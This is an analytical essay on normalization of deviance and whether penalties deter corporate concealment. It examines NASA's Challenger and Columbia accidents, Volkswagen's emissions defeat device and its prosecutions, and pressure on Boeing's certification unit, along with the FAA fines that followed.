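This answer explains the launch decision reasonably well, but the silence around it less well. In *System Effects*, Vaughan says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem. But Allinson cites testimony from a representative of the astronaut office that the astronauts knew of no concern about the O-rings. The astronauts had at least as strong a claim to know as a regulator, a board or a customer. If someone at NASA considered telling them and decided against it, a threat of punishment might have changed that decision. If it never occurred to anyone, that supports Vaughan. Allinson establishes that nobody told them, but not whether anyone considered it.

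Before publishing, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, contested her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' agreement is some support for her account, but they may have found it reassuring because it said they had done nothing dishonest. Boisjoly had less need of that reassurance because he had opposed the launch.

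### Columbia, 17 years later

Vaughan ended her book by predicting another accident. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit. Managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the wing would only need repairs after landing.

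The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. NASA at first treated foam loss as an in-flight anomaly. Sedlar and colleagues report that it became so common that NASA downgraded it to an "action item" months before the accident. They also cite an analysis of shuttle records by Dillon and colleagues, who found that anomaly reports declined in the run-up to each disaster. Dillon and colleagues think people had stopped regarding the anomalies as worth reporting. Repairs would also reduce the number of reports, but they can't explain why NASA downgraded foam loss, since foam continued to fall.

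The board found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents. By 2003, new people were making the same kind of decision about a different part. After Challenger, NASA had transferred the responsible managers or let them retire early, improved its tracking of problems, and given astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. But the safety offices still got their money from the programs they were supposed to check, and later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other improvements.

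Vaughan joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so its conclusions are not independent confirmation of her theory. The history of the foam and the refused request for images would be equally strong evidence without her involvement. The accident's implications for punishment are less clear, because a transfer or early retirement is a mild internal sanction. Columbia is evidence that replacing people isn't enough, but harsher penalties might have made their successors more careful.

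In both accidents, some engineers saw the danger before it was too late. But normalization had made flying the default, so the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove their case quickly and with poor data.

### Why a penalty might not register

Vaughan's 1998 paper used the Challenger study to argue against relying on deterrence. Once a group has normalized a practice, its members expect it to bring benefits, so they never consider the penalty, however large. Vaughan still wanted regulators to punish offenders, but alongside reforms to how organizations set goals and share information.

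The Challenger case supports this, though Vaughan doesn't spell out how. The people on the teleconference already risked killing the crew, ending their own careers and halting the shuttle program if a joint failed. If those risks didn't stop the launch, it is hard to believe that a fine on Thiokol would have.

This could have happened even if they were still calculating. NASA's management put the chance of a launch crash at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman, using past performance, put it at about 1 in 100. Suppose that losing a shuttle carries a penalty of $1 billion and that waiting for warmer weather costs $1 million. The expected penalty is $10 million at Feynman's odds, so it pays to wait, but $10,000 at management's odds, so it pays to launch. Someone who believed management's figure would wait only if the penalty exceeded $100 billion.

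But the argument is weaker for the early steps. When engineers first found erosion, they reported it as a possible danger, and a penalty could still have affected how hard they looked for the cause.

The evidence Vaughan offers from other organizations is mixed. Grabosky found the careful weighing that deterrence theory assumes in only two of 17 cases, but this is little evidence of how often people calculate when they deliberately hide something. His cases came from the Australian public sector and included excessive force by police and prison officers, wasted public money, pollution and dangers to staff. Some of this misconduct resulted from negligence, and negligent people by definition have not thought carefully about the consequences.

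Vaughan also reinterprets two famous cases that scholars usually cite as examples of amoral calculation. In the electrical equipment conspiracy, the price fixers followed the norms of their industry but knew that they were breaking the law. Those norms may have spared them guilt without removing the threat of punishment. But the fines were so small that even someone who weighed the risks and benefits perfectly might have gone on fixing prices, so the case can't show how much the norms mattered.

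The Ford Pinto case fits her argument even less well. Ford kept producing the car after people had died in it. Frank Cullen tentatively suggested that its officials regarded putting a price on deaths as normal business. Even if he was right, the officials were still calculating what each death would cost the company, and a court could have changed the result by raising that cost. Penalties may work better at a company that regards such calculations as normal than elsewhere, because its officials will include the penalties in them.

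### From mistake to concealment

Challenger is therefore the only one of these three cases that clearly fits Vaughan's argument, and she found no rule violation or deliberate hiding in it. In 1998 she called it "possible" that the same process helps to produce violations in other organizations. By 2004 she was writing more firmly that it helps to explain misconduct when it occurs. She now also cited Hannah Arendt's study of Adolf Eichmann and a book on crimes of obedience, but acknowledged that neither traces step by step how the deviance became normal. Their subjects are also very different from a company leaving something out of a report.

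The gap matters because getting used to a defect is different from getting used to hiding it. NASA's engineers recorded the erosion on chart after chart. The engineers at the infusion pump company have watched hundreds of batteries fail harmlessly. They may believe that the failures don't matter and still know that they must list all of them on the regulator's form. If they leave the failures out, they know they are breaking a rule, so a penalty for omissions could deter them even though the batteries don't worry them.

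For Vaughan's argument to apply, the omission itself has to become normal. That could happen in the same four steps. An engineer leaves one failure out of a report because the lab was unusually hot that day. A colleague questions this, and after discussing it they agree that the failure wasn't representative. The regulator accepts the report. The next report leaves out every failure that occurred above a certain temperature, and after a few years nobody remembers that anyone questioned the practice. This is plausible, but supporting it would take documents, written before any investigation, in which employees openly discuss such omissions as routine.

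### What hospitals and other industries add

Researchers have since applied the idea to fields where people do break rules, including medicine, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 publications, of which 33 met their criteria. The main themes included production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences, much as in Vaughan's account.

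That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of this literature is conceptual, so the reviewers didn't apply a standard test of research quality. Authors who looked for normalization and didn't find it would also have had little reason to write a paper. The 33 papers show that many specialists find the idea useful, but not how often normalization occurs in a hospital or a cockpit. The reviewers also left out industries such as finance, where the danger isn't physical and people may have different reasons for breaking rules.

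The medical work is closer to the problem of concealment because it deals with staff who depart from a standard and colleagues who don't report it. *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026) summarizes Banja's argument that serious departures from standards in healthcare can last for years, rarely out of malice and typically under pressure to perform. According to *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024), staff may begin by reporting near misses, poor staffing or faulty equipment. If no patient is harmed, the practice continues and eventually becomes normal. On this account, the problem can start when managers fail to act on reports, long before staff stop making them.

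An interview study of hospital staff, *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, describes a clinician who was surprised on arrival by how loosely the hospital handled requests for blood. The clinician said that after a while you accept that this is how things work. Other staff could see a problem clearly but were afraid of what would happen if they raised it.

These two kinds of silence look the same from outside. A penalty for failing to report might outweigh the fear of someone who sees the problem, but it would not influence someone who has stopped noticing it. Sedlar and colleagues describe a similar split between people who seem largely unaware that they are breaking safety rules and people who know they are and feel justified. Those who feel justified can still be afraid of getting caught.

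## Volkswagen: what the case record shows about the emissions software

In November 2006, Volkswagen engineers briefed a senior manager on software that would let the company's new diesel cars cheat American emissions tests. The manager told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. He can hardly have believed the practice was legal, so the case is very different from Challenger. The cheating went on for another nine years under a succession of managers, who repeatedly had to decide whether to continue it.

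Much of the detail comes from a statement of facts that Volkswagen and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on when the company pleaded guilty in 2017. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true and promised not to contradict it in public. It identifies the main managers only as Supervisors A to F, all of whom ranked below the management board, the executives who run a German company. Both sides acknowledged that the statement leaves out some of what they knew, so the absence of board members from it is not evidence that the board did not know about the software.

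### What the software did

A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board issues its own. The official tests run the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive in place, and follow published driving patterns. Volkswagen's software detected those patterns and let the emissions controls work properly during a test. On the road it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and respiratory disease.

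US law calls such software a defeat device. Software that weakens emissions controls isn't always illegal, because a car may need it to start or to protect the engine. But the manufacturer has to describe and justify every such function in its application for a certificate, and Volkswagen left this one out of its applications. The company sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

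### The decision to cheat, 2006 to 2007

In 1998 the United States announced much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which would apply in full from model year 2007. Selling diesel cars to Americans was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen, although the statement of facts contains no sales target. By about 2006, Supervisors B, C and F had realized they couldn't design a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers.

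They still had legal options, such as selling a less attractive car or admitting that the plan wouldn't work. The trade-off is clearest in a larger engine that Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed for the same market. The engine cleaned its exhaust with a solution of urea and water. Using enough of the solution on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have left less room in the trunk. Audi's engineers wrote software that used less of the solution outside emissions tests.

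Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea for their software from Audi, where it had the harmless-sounding name "acoustic function." On May 17, 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and could "absolutely not be used" in the American cars. In *Fumigating the Criminal Bug* (2016), the law professor J.S. Nelson traces the defeat devices to a manager's PowerPoint presentation from as early as 2006.

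Supervisor F authorized the software despite such concerns. That fall, lower-level engineers objected again, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to Supervisor B, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand. Supervisor B told them not to get caught. By October 2007, Supervisor C had taken over the department, and technical problems had led to more disagreements. After a contentious meeting, Supervisor C let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass the tests only with the software.

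Production pressure explains why the engineers had a problem. Fortune China suggests that the fraud may have begun with a fairly small number of engineers who were afraid to tell executives that the company's goals conflicted with the law. But fear of their bosses can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers explained the software to the head of their department rather than hiding it, and he made an informed choice to deceive the regulators. This is close to the executive-choice account, except that the person choosing was a middle manager who also had targets to meet. The statement doesn't mention bonuses, promotions or threats of dismissal, so it is unclear what Supervisor B stood to gain.

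Former executives have described Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive during most of the scandal, as an authoritarian boss, and others say he couldn't stand failure. He became chief executive in 2007, after Supervisor B had approved the software, so his style and any targets he set can't explain the original decision, though they may help explain why nobody reversed it.

### Reuse and repair, 2008 to 2013

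Volkswagen launched a second generation of the engine in the United States in about 2011, again with a defeat device. Every new model year also required a new application to the regulators, so employees repeated the false certification each time. Dropping the device would have been awkward because, if the new engine had met the limits without it, regulators might have asked why it behaved so differently on the road from the old one.

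In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and leaving the cars in test mode, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They fixed the cheat much as they would have fixed any other faulty component. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test.

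Volkswagen installed the improved software in new cars and later in existing ones when owners brought them in for maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

The people involved still treated the software as a secret during the phase that looks most like routine. By 2012 it was an established part of the engine, no regulator had noticed it, and engineers were discussing how to make it work better. But when engineers explained the suspected cause of the failures to Supervisors A and E in July 2012, each supervisor told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software. Some employees then objected to the steering-wheel feature and asked for a decision from higher up. Supervisor A approved it in about April 2013.

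The employees who asked for that decision may have hoped that someone would finally say no, or they may have wanted a manager to share the blame. Either way, they knew this was more than an ordinary engineering choice. The cheating had become routine by then, but the statement contains no sign that people had come to think it was legal.

### False explanations, 2014 to 2015

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned the results of a West Virginia University study that tested three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens with the smaller engine, and they emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California's regulators began asking Volkswagen why, and their questions became more specific over time.

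Supervisors A, D and E decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees attributed the results to driving patterns and technical issues when they spoke to the California board. The company also kept offering fixes that left the real cause in place. By the summer of 2015, regulators were threatening not to certify the 2016 models. On August 18, Supervisors A and D approved a script that still concealed the device, for use at a meeting with the California board the next day. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

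On September 3, Supervisor D admitted to the regulators that the device existed, but gave the false impression of not having known about it before. The EPA made the violation public on September 18. Volkswagen continued to deny that the larger Audi engine had illegal software. Audi had told the California board in March 2015 that the engine was free of the problem, and the board had approved its sale a day later. Audi's representatives did not admit to the EPA that the engine had the software until November 19.

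In this phase, the supervisors chose to hide the device from regulators even though they knew about the penalty. The clearest sign of calculation in the statement is a presentation on the university study that employees gave Supervisor E on April 28, 2014. It explained what Volkswagen might have to pay if regulators found the device, including a substantial fine for each vehicle.

The size of the penalty still mattered. By 2014 Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about five years, so it was too late to avoid the violation by obeying the law. Suppose that admitting the device would have cost $10 billion, that hiding it had an even chance of success, and that lying would have added $2 billion if regulators found out. Hiding it would then have had an expected cost of $6 billion, which is $4 billion less than confessing. If the penalty for the device had been $20 billion, hiding it would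 have cost $11 billion on average and saved $9 billion, so the larger penalty would have made lying more attractive. With the original $10 billion penalty, confessing would have been cheaper only if lying had added more than $10 billion.

A fine that might have stopped Supervisor B in 2006 could have encouraged Supervisors A, D and E to lie in 2014. A regulator who raises only the penalty for violations, and not the penalty for covering them up, may get fewer violations but more determined cover-ups.

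The threat of punishment did affect employees once it was close. In late August 2015, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was about to arrive and that they should check their files. Several took this as a hint to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen admitted that its employees had done this to protect the company and themselves from legal consequences.

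Their fear of personal liability led to more concealment. It might also be why the employee at the August 19 meeting told the truth, but conscience is an equally good explanation, and the statement doesn't include a reason.

### Who was punished

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. In the United States, penalties and compensation have cost the company more than $20 billion, according to Knauth's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026).

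Courts in the United States and Germany have sentenced former Volkswagen employees to prison, as Knauth reports. The main German trials are taking place in Braunschweig. On May 26, 2025, after almost four years of hearings, the regional court there convicted four former managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, formerly a top engineer, received two years and seven months.

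The other two sentences were suspended. Heinz-Jakob Neusser received one year and three months, according to AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025), and a former department head received one year and ten months.

None of these convictions is final. The four men see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, and in November 2026 no decision was in sight, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026). More than 18 years passed between the meeting in November 2006 and this verdict, so even a manager who had foreseen it would have had little reason to worry about it at the time.

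Winterkorn's case has not reached a verdict. Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation, alleging that he deliberately failed to inform investors in good time after learning of the software. He denies any criminal responsibility. His trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. In July 2025 the court provisionally ended the proceedings because of his health, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The court can resume them if he recovers, but as of November 2026 he remained unfit for trial.

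Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was the most senior convicted executive that Fortune identified in 2024. He confessed as part of a deal and received a suspended sentence and a fine in June 2023.

Volkswagen has also sought money from its former executives. Winterkorn agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11 million. Stadler agreed to pay €4.1 million, a little over 1% of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him. In October 2026, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Dieselskandal* reported that a court had ruled the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid, so he may have to pay more.

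Other trials continue. The fourth large fraud trial in Braunschweig originally involved eleven people, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of them in return for payments. The fifth and last opened on November 24, 2026, against six former managers and employees. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. Prosecutors accuse the defendants, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop production and sales. The defendants are presumed innocent, but if the court agrees with the prosecutors, it will have found that more people knew about the software and kept quiet.

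### Competing explanations

The scheme involved more people than the small group of engineers Volkswagen at first blamed, though such a group may have had the original idea. Six supervisors in engine development and quality management took part. Audi's engineers built their own defeat device, and an engineering company that Volkswagen half owned helped write the software.

Volkswagen also had a financial reason to say that few people knew. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *'Don't Ask, Don't Tell' Corporate Crime* (2017), the company faced $9.2 billion in damages to investors if it admitted that its top executives or board had known more than they told the public. Volkswagen later backed away from the claim about engineers.

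Volkswagen's chairman gave a broader explanation, admitting that "there was a tolerance for breaking the rules." This fits with managers overruling objections in 2006, 2007 and 2013. But the engineers who objected evidently didn't share that tolerance, and his statement doesn't identify who did. Blaming its culture can be convenient for a company, because it can then admit a fault without naming anyone who knew.

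Nelson puts most of the responsibility on middle managers. She argues that only they had the seniority and years of service to carry at least three defeat devices through a decade of engine redesigns while coordinating with an outside supplier. Top executives demanded results, didn't ask how employees achieved them, and could then plausibly deny knowing. In *Disclosure-Driven Crime* (2019), Nelson argues that executives with a duty to disclose wrongdoing learn to be willfully blind to it.

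The statement of facts strongly supports her claim about seniority. It is less clear that long service mattered, because the department at the center of the scheme repeatedly got new heads.

| Head of engine development, Volkswagen brand | Period | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor B | May 2005 to April 2007 | Approved the software in November 2006 |
| Supervisor C | May 2007 to March 2011 | Let the project continue after the October 2007 meeting |
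| Supervisor A | October 2011 to July 2013 | Had a document destroyed and approved the steering-wheel feature |
| Supervisor D | From October 2013 | Helped to hide the device from regulators in 2014 and 2015 |

Four department heads in a row approved the cheating or covered it up. Supervisor F, who stayed in the department from 2003 to 2012, could have kept the scheme going through the early changes of head, but one person's long career can't easily explain the conduct of all four. Each new head took over a product that depended on the software, along with a growing number of illegal cars on the road. This fits Vaughan's warning that whoever replaces a wrongdoer inherits the same pressures, and it suggests that removing any one of the four might have changed very little.

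Nelson's claim about willful blindness is harder to test. Prosecutors allege that Winterkorn found out about the software and kept quiet, which would make him a knowing participant. If he didn't know, evidence that warnings reached the people just below him but not him would suggest willful blindness. One email from May 2014 comes close to such evidence. In it, Supervisor D told an employee to treat the American emissions problem confidentially and mentioned being in direct touch with the head of quality management. The email shows that senior managers were sharing the news, but not how far up it went.

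Nelson also thought such schemes could grow because the law failed to hold middle managers individually accountable. That complaint was reasonable in 2016, but the Braunschweig court has since convicted managers at roughly the level she had in mind. The former chief executive has no verdict against him, so middle managers now look less protected than the people above them.

Normalization in the strict sense requires people to believe that they are complying. At Volkswagen, the 2006 email, the instruction not to get caught, the destroyed document and the 2015 script all count heavily against that. Someone applying Vaughan's theory could still point to the years of reuse without visible consequences, and to engineers who repaired a cheating device as if it were an ordinary part. Groups inside a company can also form subcultures whose members tolerate or even justify breaking the law.

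Volkswagen engineers explained the software to their department heads in plain terms, whereas at NASA information had become less clear as it moved up the hierarchy. The department heads then kept the software off the official record. Structural secrecy may still have kept the board from learning about the software, but it can't explain what the department heads did.

The looser reading that Vaughan applied to the price fixers fits better. The employees may have known the software was illegal and still come to see it as an acceptable way to get a difficult engine to market. The deletions in 2015 suggest that they could still respond to penalties.

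This evidence reveals little about motives. To convict someone of fraud, prosecutors have to prove what the person knew and intended, but not whether they acted out of ambition, fear or loyalty. Volkswagen admitted that its employees had acted at least partly for the company's benefit, but that is a standard condition for holding a company liable under US law, and it doesn't establish what any of them personally wanted.

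Testimony is also imperfect evidence. The presiding judge in the first Braunschweig trial said that several witnesses had deliberately given false or inaccurate accounts, partly because they were involved themselves. Prosecutors had dropped cases against some people in return for payments, which raised the suspicion that these people were testifying as a favor. Engineers also have an incentive to say that the pressure came from above, and executives to say that they heard nothing.

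Criminal records tend to make concealment look more deliberate than it is across companies as a whole. The record of the criminal case against Volkswagen is detailed because prosecutors could prove that people knew what they were doing. If employees at another carmaker had left a function out of an application because they sincerely thought it was legal, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case and might never have brought one.

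## Boeing: schedule pressure on employees who certify aircraft

Most of the evidence about Boeing comes from a staff survey, factory inspections and accident investigations, so it covers many people whom nobody has accused of fraud. It also concerns unusually well-defined jobs, in which people paid by Boeing inspect and approve aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. If a manager wants to deliver a jet today and one of these employees thinks it breaks the rules, the employee must choose between keeping to the schedule and disclosing the problem when deciding whether to sign the approval.

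### How Boeing certifies its own aircraft

In the 1920s, Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work. The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), lets a company with proven expertise set up a unit that acts for the FAA. Members of the unit approve designs, witness tests, inspect finished aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates, which state that an aircraft is safe to fly. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. By early 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA expert panel report *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Delegation saves the government money, as Koenig (2020) notes in *FAA*.

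When unit members certify aircraft, they are legally distinct from Boeing and have to act independently of it, but Boeing still decides their raises, promotions and furloughs. The manager at the infusion pump company risked dismissal if she hid something, whereas a unit member at Boeing may be safer signing than refusing to sign.

Signing for an aircraft that doesn't comply hides the problem from the FAA, which relies on the signature, and from the airline that buys the aircraft. Unit members can also hide a problem by not telling the FAA about it.

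### The 2016 survey

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed unit members about "undue pressure," meaning attempts to interfere with their work for the FAA. Boeing was then seeking approval for the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling jet. Two MAX aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and published the survey results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

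Of the more than 520 unit members who took part, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, add that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report it. Both figures can be right, because employees can know how to report pressure and still fear the consequences.

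The survey measured what members perceived, so it can't show how often they gave in to pressure. It covered several airliners, which makes it weak evidence about the MAX but better evidence about Boeing as a whole. Bloomberg reported that an individual gave the results to Congress and that Boeing had not handed them over with its other documents. The omission looks bad, but the committee's request may not have covered a survey about several aircraft.

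Executives also received warnings about the factory that assembled the MAX. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, wanted Boeing to pause the production line because exhausted employees were working out of sequence to keep up. Pierson said he told the head of the 737 program in July 2018 that the military would stop in such circumstances, and that the head replied, "the military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson later wrote to Muilenburg, Boeing's general counsel and the entire board. Boeing was building 52 aircraft a month until April 2019, when it cut the rate to 42. The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson described had caused either crash.

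### An alert that didn't work

The committee also described a case in which pressure may have had little to do with the silence. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. An alert was supposed to light up if their readings differed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of them didn't have.

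Boeing recorded the problem with the alert in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. The next month, a unit member agreed to wait until 2020 for the repair so that Boeing could combine it with the launch of another model. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as working. Two months later, one of Lion Air's aircraft crashed after a sensor sent false readings. A working alert might have warned the crew that flew the aircraft the day before.

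Boeing said that waiting was appropriate because the fault didn't make the aircraft less safe, and neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. But the FAA-approved design included the alert, so Boeing was required to make it work on every aircraft. Boeing also said that its senior leaders learned of the fault only after the crash, although engineers, pilots and the unit member had reviewed it in 2017.

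This looks like normalization of deviance, because the people involved wrote the fault down, discussed it and decided it was acceptable. The unsent notice doesn't fit as well, because somebody evidently thought airlines ought to know. Someone may have decided not to send it, or it may have been overlooked amid other work.

The committee found other cases in which unit members didn't pass on important information. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that one member raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA.

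### Pressure in South Carolina

In August 2020 the FAA proposed two fines totaling $1.25 million over Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. The larger, for $1,066,655, was partly because some members of the unit allegedly reported to managers whom the FAA had not approved to supervise them (FAA, 2020). The agency also alleged that managers outside the unit had pressured members between September 2018 and May 2019.

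Anchorage Daily News (2020) reported that the FAA accused at least four senior Boeing managers, including the vice president of 787 operations, of harassing inspectors to make them work faster, threatening to replace them, and waiting outside aircraft to time them. The FAA also alleged that a highly qualified manager lost the chance to interview for a promotion after reporting undue pressure.

The other fine, for $184,522, concerned events on February 26, 2020, when managers wanted to deliver a 787 to United Airlines by 4 p.m. An inspector found that a light near seat 50 didn't work. A supplier's technician replaced it without the required instructions and falsely recorded that the work was done properly. At least four senior managers came to the aircraft, and one complained loudly that there were no instructions. The inspectors refused to approve the aircraft until someone resolved the problem.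 United took delivery later that day, so the managers were trying to avoid a delay of a few hours at most.

By then both MAX aircraft had crashed, and federal prosecutors had demanded records from the South Carolina factory. In October 2019 a senior Boeing engineer had also told Congress that the company regularly trained managers in what counts as undue pressure. If the managers at the aircraft had taken that training, they can't easily claim they didn't know what undue pressure was.

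The FAA concluded that unit members had done their duty in both cases despite the pressure. This is encouraging, but the FAA is more likely to hear about pressure that failed. A member who refuses to sign may complain, while one who gives in has a reason to keep quiet, as does the manager who applied the pressure.

Boeing said that it had investigated the allegations and reported them to the FAA itself. The two sides settled in February 2021 for $1,217,854. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) explains that the agency reexamined its evidence and dropped the charge that Boeing had retaliated against the manager who complained, which reduced the penalty by $33,333. The small reduction suggests that retaliation would have cost Boeing little even if the FAA had proved it.

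### The expert panel and the missing bolts

Congress passed a law in 2020 that allowed larger fines for undue pressure and required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews before reporting in February 2024. Some employees told the panel that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them less frank.

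In 2021 Boeing separated the unit from the business divisions and design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members. The panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings, and employees doubted that they could report problems safely. In remarks published by her office in April 2024, Senator Cantwell said that interference was still happening.

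The panel also found that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses in 2022, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. In 2020 the board had allowed Boeing to take back bonuses from executives who break safety rules or negligently supervise someone who does, but only if the violation could seriously harm Boeing, its customers or the public. A manager who shouts at an inspector over a light would probably keep the bonus. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

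On January 5, 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, a door plug covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though the pilots landed safely. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, according to its report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

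Boeing's rules allowed only specialized workers to open or close door plugs, but none was on duty when somebody closed the plug that later blew out. Nobody documented the work properly, so no inspector knew to check it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators still didn't know who had put the plug back without its bolts.

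Alaska Airlines was entitled to know that its aircraft lacked four bolts, but possibly nobody at Boeing knew either. A worker might have skipped the paperwork to avoid a slow inspection, which would be concealment under production pressure, or might not have known that the job required paperwork. The missing record is consistent with both explanations. A heavier penalty for concealment might have deterred a worker who skipped the paperwork deliberately, but one who didn't know it was required would have needed better training.

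### The 2025 fine and what became of it

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319, the legal maximum, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA (2025) listed hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier's, some connected with the door plug. It also said that Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. According to the FAA, an employee outside Boeing's certification unit had pressured a member of the unit to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply.

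Boeing said it regretted the door plug accident and was reviewing the proposed fine, which it paid in full in January 2026. The public learned of the payment only on September 2, when the FAA told Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

The FAA had already tried a more elaborate penalty in 2015, when Boeing paid $12 million to settle more than a dozen investigations, some of which had found falsified paperwork. Boeing also promised to meet targets for improvement, and if it missed them, it would owe more money without the right to appeal. The FAA (2021) later charged it another $5.4 million, partly because some managers had not given compliance enough priority.

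| Date of settlement or payment | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $12 million | Falsified paperwork, ignored procedures and other violations |
| February 2021 | $5.4 million | Missed improvement targets from the 2015 agreement |
| February 2021 | $1.2 million | Pressure on unit members in South Carolina and improper structure of the unit |
| January 2026 | $3.1 million | Hundreds of quality violations, two unairworthy aircraft and pressure on a unit member |

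These penalties did not end the pressure. The managers in South Carolina pressured inspectors while Boeing still faced the threat of more fines under the 2015 agreement. Less than three years after Boeing paid a penalty for that conduct, another employee pressured another unit member for the same reason.

This shows that the fines didn't eliminate the pressure, but they may have reduced it. The 2020 case involved at least four senior managers over many months, whereas the FAA mentioned only one pressured sign-off in 2025, though it may have missed others. Boeing also reorganized the unit between the two cases, but two fatal crashes, a criminal case and a new law each probably influenced that decision more than a $1.2 million fine. Repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions would be a better test. If the share of members reporting pressure had fallen from 39% to, say, 10%, the repeat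 violation would look much less damning.

### Too small a fine, or the wrong party?

Senator Richard Blumenthal called the 2025 fine inadequate and said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft, most of them the MAX, was worth $22 billion, or about $96 million per aircraft. The fine was about 3% of the price of one aircraft. The four payments in the table total about $22 million, less than a quarter of that price.

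Boeing gains less from a hasty signature than the price of the aircraft, because it would normally fix the aircraft and sell it anyway. If the repair takes a week and Boeing borrows at 5% a year, being paid $96 million a week earlier is worth about $92,000. If Boeing expected a $3.1 million fine for that one signature, a 3% chance of detection would make waiting cheaper.

But the $3.1 million fine covered hundreds of violations. If there were 300 of equal weight, each cost Boeing about $10,000, while delaying one aircraft by a day costs about $13,000 in interest. If each violation avoided a day's delay, Boeing would have saved more than it paid in fines even if the FAA had caught every violation. On these assumptions, Blumenthal is right that the fine was too small.

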